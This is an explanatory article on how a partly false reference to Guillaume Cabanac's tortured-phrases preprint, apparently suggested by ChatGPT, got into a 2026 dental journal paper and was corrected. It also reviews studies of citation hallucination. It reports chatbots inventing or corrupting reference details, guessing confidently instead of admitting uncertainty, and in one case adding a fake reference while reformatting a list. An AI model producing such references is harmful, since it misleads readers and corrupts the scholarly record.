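# The false reference to Guillaume Cabanac in the International Dental Journal (2026)

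## What happened?

In January 2026 the *International Dental Journal* published a paper about ChatGPT and the carbon footprint of dental practices. Its reference list falsely credited Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who hunts for fabricated research papers, and two of his colleagues with an article in *Nature*. The three had written the work in 2021, but no journal had published it. Cabanac found the false reference within weeks and reported it publicly, and the journal corrected it in March. A co-author of the dental paper traced the mistake to a chatbot's suggestion.

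A reference is an entry in a paper's list of sources, and a citation is the place in the text that points to it, often a small raised number. Many references include a DOI, a permanent identifier that should lead to one specific publication when a reader enters it on the DOI system's website. Cabanac's 2021 work was a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly without formally publishing it in a journal. Researchers often cite preprints, which is fine as long as the reference makes clear that the work is a preprint and where to find it.

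ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next. LLMs sometimes produce details that look right but are wrong, which people in the field call hallucinations. *Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology*, from the French research organisation CEA, gives a reference to a non-existing article as its example. A hallucinated reference is one in which an LLM invented some or all of the details. It is non-existent if it matches no real work, and garbled if the work is real but the journal, the DOI or some other detail is wrong. The reference to Cabanac was garbled, because a search for its title would have found a genuine paper by the people named.

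### From publication to correction

PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers, dates *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026) to 3 January 2026. The paper is in volume 76 of the journal, and Dental Tribune, a trade news outlet that summarised the study for dentists, placed it in the February issue. The paper lists access dates for its web sources from 16 May to 24 October 2025, so the writing goes back well into that year.

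Later in January Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature, notified Cabanac that a new paper had cited him. The reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. He reported the problem that month on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers.

In March the journal issued a correction, also called a corrigendum, which changes a published paper without retracting it. In April a feature in *Nature*, the journal that the false reference had named, made the case widely known. The journalists Miryam Naddaf and Elizabeth Quill wrote it.

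Readers can check part of this account in the dental paper. The false entry is number 11 of 23 in the reference list, and in the PubMed Central text it names Cabanac and his two co-authors, with 2021 as the year and *Nature* as the journal. The paper also gives its authors, publication date and study design. *Nature* is the only source for how Cabanac learned of the entry and what the co-author said about its origin. Duane and colleagues describe at length how they prompted ChatGPT for carbon estimates, but they do not describe using it to find entry 11.

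### The people and the journal

Cabanac is known for detecting fake research. Hautemulle (2022) profiled him in *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science*, on the news site of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, after *Nature* had named him one of ten people who helped shape science in 2021. He earned that place with the Problematic Paper Screener, a program he built with Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, and Alexander Magazinov, a Russian mathematician. The false reference names both colleagues alongside him.

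The screener looks for what the three call tortured phrases. Someone faking a paper can evade plagiarism detectors by running copied text through paraphrasing software, which replaces words with synonyms but also garbles technical terms. For example, "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness" and "kidney failure" becomes "kidney disappointment". Hautemulle explained that each night the program searched the 120 million publications in the Dimensions database for such phrases, using a list that then had 550 entries. About fifty researchers and enthusiasts supplied new phrases, and the team flagged suspect papers on PubPeer. The program found at least two tortured phrases in more than 1,500 of the nearly 6 million articles from 2021, compared with 416 articles from 2018.

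When chatbots arrived, Cabanac began to look for their traces as well. In 2023 he told Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retractions and research misconduct, about papers that contained the words "Regenerate response". This was the label of a button in ChatGPT, and authors had evidently copied it along with the chatbot's text. By then he had reported more than 30 of these papers on PubPeer. He did not object to software that helps people write, and said he used translation tools himself and corrected their mistakes. But he called it unacceptable to have a system generate things the researchers never had in mind, such as text with "references to works they didn't even read".

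The dental paper differs from the fake articles that paper mills produce for sale, because its authors are academics with a record in the subject. Brett Duane is an associate professor in public dental health at Trinity College Dublin. His university profile, *Dr. Brett Duane*, describes him as a leading authority on sustainable dentistry with more than 30 years of clinical and academic experience. His co-authors are Paul Ashley and James Larkin. The paper lists two affiliations for the group, Trinity's School of Dentistry and the Eastman Dental Institute at University College London. The authors also printed their prompts and test data in full, so anyone with a ChatGPT account can repeat the exercise.

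The *International Dental Journal* dates from 1950, according to its catalogue record, National Library of Medicine's *International dental journal*, and Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, has published it since 2021. It is the official journal of the FDI World Dental Federation, which represents national dental associations. The journal has been open access, and so free to read, since the start of 2021, according to a call for papers, FDI World Dental Federation's *International Dental Journal*. Elsevier already knew of Cabanac's work, as Hautemulle listed it among a dozen publishers that had approached Cabanac's team by 2022 about running the Problematic Paper Screener on manuscripts before publication.

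### The dental study

Duane had earlier helped build an Excel carbon calculator for dentists, which Duane, Steinbach and Mackenzie (2024) described in the *British Dental Journal*. Some users liked it and others struggled with the spreadsheet. The 2026 paper examines whether ChatGPT could do the same job through conversation, and how much the results depend on the wording of the request.

Duane and colleagues tried three prompts. The first was a single sentence that asked for a carbon footprint for "my dental practice", with recommendations and references, but gave no information about the practice. The second was a long script that told ChatGPT to act as a carbon calculator for dental clinics and ask the user fifteen questions about opening days, staff, travel, waste, energy, water and spending. It also supplied the emission factors, which are the kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent to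 count for each mile, bag of waste, kilowatt-hour or pound spent. The third prompt kept all of this and added an instruction to take recommendations only from the Centre for Sustainable Healthcare's guide to sustainable dentistry, which Duane and colleagues had helped produce.

The test used mock data from the earlier Excel paper. The imaginary practice opens 220 days a year, has the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff and sees patients 2,654 times. Its staff drive 587.5 miles a week, and it spends about £45,455 a year on equipment and materials. The authors had asked ChatGPT not to remember earlier prompts, but found that it seemed to learn from them anyway, so they ran the tests on two accounts, Duane's and Larkin's.

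The practice's annual footprint was 32.85 tonnes according to the spreadsheet and 32.86 tonnes according to ChatGPT with the scripted prompts. With the one-sentence prompt, ChatGPT produced a figure of 675 tonnes, about twenty times too high. It based that figure on published data, without requesting any information about the practice.

The close match is not very impressive, because the script leaves little to do except multiply and add. Gas is a typical line: 11,457 kilowatt-hours at 0.21 kg each makes 2,406 kg. Patient travel also requires scaling up a sample, from about 102 kg for 30 patients to 9,040 kg for 2,654 visits. The comparison shows that ChatGPT could collect the inputs and do the sums, but not that it knew anything reliable about dental emissions, and the 675-tonne figure suggests that it did not.

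The spreadsheet and ChatGPT results differed only for waste. The paper's table gives 232.2 kg for the spreadsheet and 246.1 kg for ChatGPT, but the running text swaps the two figures. The totals match only the table. Multiplying the listed bags by the script's emission factors over 44 five-day weeks also gives ChatGPT's figure of 246.1 kg. The spreadsheet's figure may differ because it used unrounded inputs.

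The recommendations varied more than the sums. The first prompt produced general advice with sources, including the websites of the Eco-Dentistry Association and the American Dental Association. The authors had not known the first of these sites. The paper includes both in its reference list and discloses that ChatGPT had pointed to them. The second prompt produced twelve recommendations suited to the practice but no sources. The third produced seventeen according to the results section (sixteen according to the discussion), and these drew on Wikipedia as well as the guide, although the prompt had allowed only the guide.

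Duane and colleagues concluded that dentists should consider the third prompt. They acknowledged that their comparison of the outputs was partly subjective, that the emission factors apply to the United Kingdom, and that no real practice had yet tried the method. They also thought ChatGPT's suggestions were not yet as accurate or complete as those from traditional, peer-reviewed methods.

The paper cites entry 11, the false reference, in its introduction, in a passage on ChatGPT's weaknesses. A few lines earlier, the same passage warns that tools like ChatGPT can produce references to sources that do not exist, and cites entry 10, a real article on the subject. None of the paper's carbon figures depends on entry 11.

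## What did the false reference say, and what is the real work?

In the PubMed Central text, entry 11 is titled "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science". *Nature* never published such an article. The real work, *Tortured phrases*, is a preprint that Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov posted in July 2021 on arXiv, an online archive of research papers.

| Field | Entry 11 | The preprint |
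|---|---|---|
| Authors | Cabanac, Labbé, Magazinov | The same three, in the same order |
| Year | 2021 | 2021 |
| Title | "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science" | The same words, then "Evidence of critical issues affecting established journals" |
| Journal | *Nature* | None (posted on arXiv) |
| DOI | One that did not lead to the preprint | One that leads to the preprint on arXiv |

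The shortened title is unremarkable, since people often drop a subtitle. The DOI is harder to judge because *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) does not give the DOI or where it led. It may have matched nothing or belonged to another publication. Readers can tell something is wrong when a DOI is dead, but a DOI that opens an unrelated paper can look like a working link to anyone who doesn't read the page.

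The wrong journal is the more serious error. *Nature* sends research papers to outside experts before accepting them, so a reader who sees its name will assume the work passed a demanding review. No journal had accepted the preprint, and five years later Cabanac's team still listed it as a preprint on its *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page, last updated in June 2026.

*Nature* did cover the work, though. In August 2021 it ran a short news item, *'Tortured phrases' give away fabricated research papers* (2021), which has a different title and its own DOI. The detector page mentions this coverage beside the preprint, with the words "Featured in Nature". An LLM might have turned coverage in *Nature* into publication there. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the entry names that journal.

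### What the preprint found

The preprint introduced the term "tortured phrases". Its best-known example became "counterfeit consciousness", but Cabanac and colleagues also found "profound neural organization" used for "deep neural network". Other papers had "irregular timberland" for "random forest" and "innocent Bayes" for "naïve Bayes", both standard machine learning methods.

The three collected such phrases from computer science papers, matched each with the standard term, and searched for them in the Dimensions database in May 2021. *Using Tortured Phrases to Spot Problematic Papers*, a post on the blog Plagiarism Today, says the search found some 860 papers. The preprint also mentions early searches that suggested there were several thousand across the major databases.

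To find out where the phrases came from, they fed the correct terms into Spinbot, a free paraphrasing website, and got tortured phrases back. "Big data" became "enormous data", "huge data" or "large data", depending on the run. When they entered the proverb about the road to hell and good intentions, one result was "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals."

Many of the phrases appeared in one Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, which had suddenly begun to accept far more articles, and to accept them faster. Editorial assessment took under 30 days for 389 of the 467 articles in volumes 80 to 83. Some authors had affiliations that were odd for a journal about microprocessors, such as a school of musicology.

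Cabanac and colleagues ran the abstracts of those 389 articles through a detector for text from GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1, and 81% of the abstracts scored 0.9 or higher. Among 139,236 abstracts from other Elsevier articles of 2021, only 3% scored that high. Machine translation can also produce high scores, so they tested its effect. They took 50 abstracts from a respected mathematical society's journals, all of which had scored below 0.9, and used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese and back. After this, 20% scored 0.9 or higher. So did 36% of 50 abstracts translated from a Chinese journal.

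The samples of 50 are small, so the paper allows a margin of about 23 percentage points on them, compared with about 8 for the 389. The gap remains after allowing for both margins, so translation alone does not seem to explain the journal's scores. However, a high score cannot show that a particular article is bad, as the paper acknowledges.

So they also read some of the papers. An article about heart valve replacement contained a circuit diagram for a water leak detector, taken from an electronics website. Another cited references 16 and 17, but its list had only 15. An article on blockchain finance was the closest case to the dental one. Its reference list included entries that the three could not match to any real work. The links in these entries were broken or led to unrelated publications, and some of the titles contained tortured phrases. Cabanac was documenting false references more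 than a year before ChatGPT existed, and rewriting software had probably produced the ones in this article.

The preprint estimates that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable articles. By mid-July 2021 Elsevier had issued expressions of concern for six of the journal's special issues. These notices warn readers that a paper is in doubt while someone assesses it. The team's method has since spread, and the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* now list twelve publishers that use the screener in some form, including Elsevier and Springer Nature.

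Cabanac and colleagues discussed the suspect articles in the text but left them out of the reference list, so as not to "distort the scholarly record" by adding to those articles' citation counts.

### Does the preprint support the sentence that cites it?

Duane and colleagues cited entry 11 for the claim that ChatGPT, when used in sustainability assessments, may overlook relevant datasets that few people cite, leave out whole categories of environmental information, or give biased results because of ranking algorithms or access restrictions.

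The preprint is about reworded and machine-generated text in published papers. It covers none of these worries about using a chatbot for research, though each is plausible. It doesn't discuss environmental data or how a chatbot finds or ranks information, and it could not have assessed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later, in November 2022.

A more generous reading is that the reference was meant for the next claim in the dental paper, that ChatGPT "frequently produces flawed outputs", which has no reference. The preprint fits slightly better there, because it shows how software that generates or rewrites text can put nonsense into the literature, and it calls for a debate about whether such software belongs in scientific writing at all. It would still be a weak source for a claim about how often ChatGPT goes wrong.

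A reader given the correct details would have found the preprint, but no evidence in it for the sentence that cites it. This is a separate fault from the false journal and DOI. In March the journal changed the entry to cite the preprint, which corrected the description of the source but did not make the source relevant.

The paper warns about hallucinated references, citing a 2023 article by Alkaissi and McFarlane in the journal *Cureus* (entry 10). Duane and colleagues also used "the inclusion of verifiable references" as one of their criteria for assessing ChatGPT's advice for dental practices. They therefore knew the risk and had a standard for judging it, but the false entry was in their own reference list.

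### Entries 18 and 19

Duane and colleagues cited entries 18 and 19 in their reference list together for the claim that prompt tuning can greatly influence the quality of an LLM's output, especially in specialised tasks. The two entries have the same six authors in the same order, but different titles. Entry 18 is titled "Pre-train prompting for few-shot learning" and has an arXiv address. Entry 19 is titled "Pre-train, prompt, and predict", with a long subtitle, and gives the source as *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2022.

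The address in entry 18 leads to the work in entry 19, *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). This preprint is a long survey of ways to get useful results from language models by wording the input well. Entry 18 is therefore also garbled, with the right authors and a working address but the wrong title. The false title is close to the real one, and "few-shot" learning, which means learning from a handful of examples, appears in the survey's abstract.

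The two references appear to be separate sources, but both are to the same survey. It supports the main part of the claim, since Liu and colleagues wrote that the choice of prompt has a large effect on accuracy. The term "prompt tuning" is slightly inaccurate, though. In the survey, it covers methods that adjust a prompt's numerical parameters through training, whereas the dental paper uses it to mean directing ChatGPT to a trusted guide.

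A chatbot may have written entry 18, but the mistake could also be human. An LLM can put a jumbled title on a real address, and Duane has said that the team used ChatGPT to help find possible references. But his explanation to *Nature* concerned only the Cabanac entry, and people garbled references long before chatbots. An author might have typed the title from memory, or saved the preprint under a working label and later added the journal version without noticing that the two were the same. Authors can also pick up bad entries from Google Scholar or reference management software, as Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) warned in *HalluCitation Matters*, a study of false references at computational linguistics conferences. Entry 18 shows that nobody compared the title with the page behind the link, but not who or what got the title wrong.

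### Garbled or non-existent?

The article cited in the Cabanac entry appears not to exist. It is not in *Nature*, the journal named in the entry, and the DOI does not lead to it. Cabanac told Naddaf and Quill that he could not recognise the reference attributed to him. They call it "invalid", the word they use elsewhere in the feature for references to publications that do not seem to exist.

Researchers' rules for counting false references do not settle the matter either. Sakai and colleagues first compared titles by computer, counting the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, dividing by the length of the longer title, and subtracting the result from 1. A human then checked any reference whose best match scored below 0.9. Entry 11's title has 61 characters and the preprint's has 121, so the missing subtitle alone would lower the score to about 0.5.

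The human checkers counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details were wrong, such as the title, authors, venue (the journal or conference) or page numbers. Entry 11 has the wrong venue, and a strict checker could count its bad DOI or missing subtitle as a second error. But the rule covers both invented works and badly described real ones, so counting entry 11 as hallucinated would not mean that the work it cites doesn't exist.

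The case for calling the reference garbled is simpler, because the title, authors and year all point to the preprint and no other work is a serious candidate. The same three people also published an article on tortured phrases in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but it appeared in 2022 and has a quite different title.

Retraction Watch reported a similar case in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*. A paper in a pharmaceutical journal credited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, with a 2019 *Nature* article called "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research". Oransky never wrote it. Both he and Cabanac work on research integrity, and both false references name *Nature*, but unlike the title in the Cabanac reference, this one does not belong to a real article. Five of the pharmaceutical paper's 17 references did not appear to exist.

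The Cabanac entry is better described as garbled. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 fabricated references at the AI conference NeurIPS, separates total fabrication from "partial attribute corruption", in which real and false details are mixed. The Cabanac entry fits the second category. The analysis also describes such mixing as strategic, but nothing suggests that anyone involved in the dental paper meant to deceive. By Duane's account, the entry came from an LLM's suggestion, so it was also a hallucinated reference, though most of its details were true.

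Because of this distinction, the journal could replace the Cabanac entry with a real work once someone noticed it. An editor could only delete the Oransky entry, and would then have to ask what had supported the sentence that cited it.

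## How does a chatbot produce a reference like this?

An LLM without a search tool writes references the way it writes everything else, by predicting one small piece of text at a time, instead of looking them up. These pieces are called tokens, and each is a whole word or a fragment of one. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

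A reference written this way depends on its own beginning. If the parts come in the usual order, and leaving out the year, the probability of the whole entry is:

P(authors) × P(title, given the authors) × P(journal, given the authors and title) × P(DOI, given all of these)

The chatbot predicts each part of the reference from the parts before it, even if those parts are wrong. This basic process does not include checking the finished reference against a library catalogue.

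Some parts of a reference are also much easier to predict than others. The author names and title of a well-known paper appear together in many documents, so the most likely continuation is often the true one. A DOI is harder to predict because only its opening depends on the publisher, and the rest usually includes a serial number that nobody could work out from the title. A model that has not memorised the number can still produce one in the right format.

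### The Cabanac entry as an illustration

Nobody has published the chat behind entry 11, so this section can only illustrate how a model could produce such an entry.

Suppose a user asks for a source on the dangers of machine-written text in science. "Tortured phrases" is a distinctive term, and Cabanac's name often appears near it. Once the model has written "Cabanac", it is likely to add his two co-authors' names and then the title of their best-known joint work, perhaps without its subtitle.

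The chatbot writes the journal name next. There is no correct journal, but most scientific references have a journal name after the title. *Nature* fits there, and it is one of the most famous names in science.

A wrong guess about the journal can also produce a wrong DOI, because the DOI then has to fit *Nature*. *Nature*'s 2021 news item on tortured phrases has the DOI 10.1038/d41586-021-02134-0, in which "021" matches the year. A model that has already written "Nature" and "2021" could get as far as "021" by following the pattern. The next five digits are harder to guess, because there are 100,000 possible combinations and the title gives no clue to the right one. The preprint's real DOI starts with 10.48550, which belongs to arXiv and would be unlikely to follow "Nature".

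The DOI in the false reference to Ivan Oransky, 10.1038/d41586-019-02054-z, has the same parts in the same order, with "019" for the supposed year of publication. *Do you notice anything unusual or potentially problematic with this reference list?*, a web page that attributes the list to ChatGPT, reproduces the reference with this DOI.

Training could also have linked the preprint with *Nature*, because other outlets repeated the story in the news item. For example, *Bizarre phrases betray fake research papers* (Johnston, 2021), in Physics World, mentions "an amusing news article in Nature" and names Cabanac in the next sentence. A model trained on text like this could learn to connect Cabanac, tortured phrases, 2021 and *Nature* because they appear close together.

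This is a conjecture. A model might also write "Nature" because it appears in so many references. If the DOI in entry 11 is the news item's, the two records were almost certainly merged, but Naddaf and Quill did not give that DOI.

### Why a model guesses at all

Predicting text piece by piece explains the form of a false reference, but it explains less well why the model doesn't leave out the DOI or admit that it has none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute models' false statements in general to the statistics of the first stage of training and the scoring of the tests that developers use afterwards. They argue that next-word prediction is not the root of the problem, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

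In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn facts that follow patterns, such as spelling, well, but other facts are arbitrary. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it has to have seen the date in the text. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary.

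Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model will be asked about those too.

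The proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of recognising a valid one. In its simplest form, the result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate measures how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid answers from wrong ones, in a test set with equal numbers of each. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies, and is usually small after pretraining. For example, suppose a DOI has one right string and 99,999 wrong ones in the same format. If the model can separate them no better than chance, the misclassification rate is one half. The second term is tiny, so the bound is close to 1, and nearly every DOI the model writes will be wrong.

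This result is about averages and cannot explain any single entry. The tortured phrases preprint attracted a lot of attention, so its real DOI probably appeared in training text more than once. But no *Nature* article with that title ever existed, so once the model had named *Nature*, there was no correct DOI it could have learned.

Kalai and colleagues also gave three chatbots a task close to producing a reference: naming the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation without web search. The correct title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. It had the right university and roughly the right subject. The other two chatbots gave different titles and placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007.

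Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because most of the tests that developers compete on mark answers only as right or wrong. Nine of the ten popular tests they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test a guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

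They propose telling the model the confidence level, t, it should reach before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip). A guess that is 40% likely to be right then scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average, so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

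| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score, guess 40% likely to be right | Average score, guess 80% likely to be right | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Right-or-wrong marking treats a missing DOI and a false one as equally bad, although a writer can look up a missing DOI in a minute and a false one can end up in print. The argument about scoring is convincing but theoretical, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rules to see how much less it would hallucinate.

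### Real parts in a false reference

If this account is right, a chatbot should get the arbitrary parts of a reference wrong more often than the memorable ones, and make more errors on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) provides evidence on both points. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o, then a widely used model, for six short literature reviews about three mental disorders, each with at least 20 references. They searched for every reference in Google Scholar and other databases, and finally in the journal issues themselves.

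GPT-4o produced 176 references, of which 35 (just under 20%) matched no real work. Of the 141 that pointed to real works, 64 (45%) had errors in the details. Altogether, 56% of the references were non-existent or inaccurate.

In references to real works, the list of authors was wrong in 15% of cases and the journal in another 15%, but the DOI was wrong in 38% of those that gave one. References to non-existent works usually had DOIs too. Of 33 such DOIs, 12 led nowhere and 21 led to unrelated articles.

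Non-existent references were also more common for disorders that researchers have studied less. They made up 6% of the references on major depression, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The effect of narrower questions was less clear. A specialised review of binge eating disorder had far more non-existent references than a general one (46% against 17%), but for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised review had slightly fewer. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so differences between single reviews could easily be due to chance.

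These are GPT-4o's rates from mid-2025 and do not describe current models. They are relevant because Duane and colleagues were working on the dental paper in the same year. The paper does not give the version of ChatGPT they used.

Naddaf and Quill took apart one reference that an AI had generated in a 2025 study:

| Part | What the AI wrote | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| First author | Schleider, J. L. | Has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers' mental health |
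| Co-authors | Abel, M. R., and Weisz, J. R. | Both have published with Schleider |
| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article exists, but the authors have used some of the same words in other titles |
| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | A real journal |
| Volume and pages | 18, 351–378 | The volume is plausible for 2022, and the pages for the volume |
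| DOI | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 | Leads nowhere, but starts like the journal's real DOIs |

Each part of the reference follows sensibly from the parts before it. Experts in the field might find it more convincing than outsiders would, because experts know these people work together on this subject.

Joe Shockman calls such references "Frankenstein" citations, after the monster assembled from parts of different bodies. He is the chief executive of Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers. The name suits the Schleider reference better than the Cabanac one, in which only the journal and DOI did not belong.

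*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found that models distort real references much more often than they invent entirely new ones. Naser asked ten models for references in four fields, without requiring them to search, and compared 69,557 references with three scholarly databases. Among those that failed his strict test, 58% were probably real works with faulty details, 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

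Entry 11 shows how strict the strict test is. Naser's score is out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The title score depends on the share of words that two titles have in common. Entry 11 has 9 of the 16 words in the preprint's full title, which earns about 34 points, and the authors and year would bring the total to about 74. Entry 11 would therefore count as hallucinated under the strict threshold of 80, but as real under the looser threshold of 65. The false journal and DOI don't affect either result.

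Naser also gave each model the same prompt three times. References that appeared in only one run matched a real work 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those that appeared in at least two. Guesses vary from run to run, while well-learned facts tend to stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 study with a similar result, in which models gave inconsistent author lists for works they had invented but recalled those for real works accurately. Repeating a question is therefore a useful way to flag suspect references, though a model can also repeat a mistake.

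A chatbot can also introduce errors into a correct reference. Retraction Watch's *Journal taking ‘corrective actions’ after learning author used ChatGPT to update references* (2024) covers a geography paper whose authors had submitted correct references. One of them then used ChatGPT, instead of ordinary reference software, to insert the citations and the reference list, which introduced errors. The journal's editor, Krithika Srinivasan, said none of the works were made up. The model had been given the correct details, but it generated new text instead of copying a record. The dental case probably began differently, since Duane traced entry 11 to an LLM's suggestion, but a later round of formatting could have introduced similar errors.

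### What changes when the chatbot can search?

Many chatbots now search before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds relevant documents and adds their text to the prompt, so the model can draw on them as well as on its training. How much this helps depends on what the software searches and whether the model still writes the reference itself.

Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design that prevents almost all non-existent references. It works on a closed database of scholarly papers:

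1. The database gives each passage a unique code, and a search returns passages together with their codes.
2. The model writes its answer and puts only a code where the citation should go.
3. Ordinary software, with no LLM involved, checks that the code belongs to a passage the search returned.
4. The software replaces the code with the authors, title, journal and DOI from the database.

The model never writes a DOI, so it cannot invent one. The database can still contain mistakes, such as a wrong year for a paper that exists as both a preprint and a journal article. The model can also cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not support. Tay, a librarian, notes that software exists to catch this but is not foolproof. With this design, entry 11 would have had the right DOI and no false journal, but it could still have been irrelevant to the sentence that cited it.

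Searching the open web is less safe, because the web already contains false references. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.2 Instant, about a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. The chatbot replied that the paper existed and gave as its source a web page that cited the same false reference. The paid version only sometimes recognised the paper as fake. Some of the articles citing the fake paper were dated 2019 and 2021, so a person may well have made the original mistake. Entry 11 could mislead a chatbot in the same way wherever the uncorrected text of the dental paper is still online.

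It is not clear whether ChatGPT was searching the web when it suggested the Cabanac reference. In the experiments Duane and colleagues describe, ChatGPT recommended live websites, and they wrote that it could not draw on sources behind paywalls or logins. This suggests that they were familiar with a version that had web access. If ChatGPT was searching, it might have found *Nature*'s news item and mixed its details with the preprint's.

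### How well do newer models do?

Tests from 2026 show that the problem has shrunk in some models but has not gone away. Without required retrieval, the strict error rates of Naser's ten models ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the looser threshold, the rates ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%. The strict error rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for recent references than for foundational ones, as one would expect if the models rely on what they have seen often.

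*GhostCite* (2026) found an even wider range across 13 models, from 14% invalid references for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. Turning on web search had no consistent effect, which fits Tay's point that web access is not enough if the model still composes the entry.

The most relevant test for present-day use is by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references, with web search switched on. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. Most of the faults were omissions, such as a missing DOI, which are much less serious than made-up details. The models invented only 1.8% of the details outright.

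The arbitrary details were still among the weakest:

| Detail | GPT-4o, June 2025: wrong | Three models with web search, 2026: wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 15% | 9% |
| Title | 16% | 19% |
| Journal or conference | 15% | 12% |
| Year | 23% | 12% |
| Volume | 30% | 17% |
| Pages | 30% | 23% |
| DOI | 38% | 25% |

Comparing the two columns is not a fair way to measure progress. Linardon and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own sources, counted errors only in the real ones, and did not count missing details as errors. Rao and Callison-Burch named the paper in advance, counted missing details as failures, and for authorship checked only the first author's surname. The order within each column is more informative, and the DOI has the worst result in both.

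Even with search, the models did worse on less familiar papers. They got 92.7% of the details right for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. On the recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% right, while the other two got less than 60%. The models also confused preprints with published versions, for example by listing a conference paper as an arXiv preprint. Entry 11 has the opposite error. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

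Rao and Callison-Burch then added a tool that fetches a paper's official record from its identifier, without using an LLM. The models searched and wrote their references as before, then revised them against the fetched records in a separate step. The share of completely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into 0.8% of the details that had been correct. When the models searched and used the tool in a single step, they introduced errors into 4.8%.

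## Why did the checks before publication miss it?

Anyone who opened the DOI in entry 11 would have seen that it did not lead to the preprint. The authors, editors, peer reviewers and production staff all handled the paper before it appeared, but there is little public information about what they checked. Most of this explanation therefore relies on what usually happens at each stage.

### The authors

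Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the references ChatGPT had helped to find "were all independently reviewed and verified". He also called entry 11 "a corrupted citation" that the team had added inadvertently during drafting. The authors would have noticed the problem if they had opened every DOI in the final list, but both statements can be true. The authors may have verified ChatGPT's suggestions early on and added the faulty entry later, or they may have searched for the title, found the genuine preprint and taken that as confirmation.

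Errors can enter a reference list just before submission. In the statistics blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica describes a friend who gave an LLM a complete and correct reference list just before a deadline and asked it to fix minor formatting. The model added a reference to a non-existent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors. The friend noticed the error only after submitting.

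Abbonato (2026) explains in *CheckIfExist* that reference managers such as Zotero, Mendeley and EndNote store whatever details they receive without verifying them, so they give no warning when a DOI is made up.

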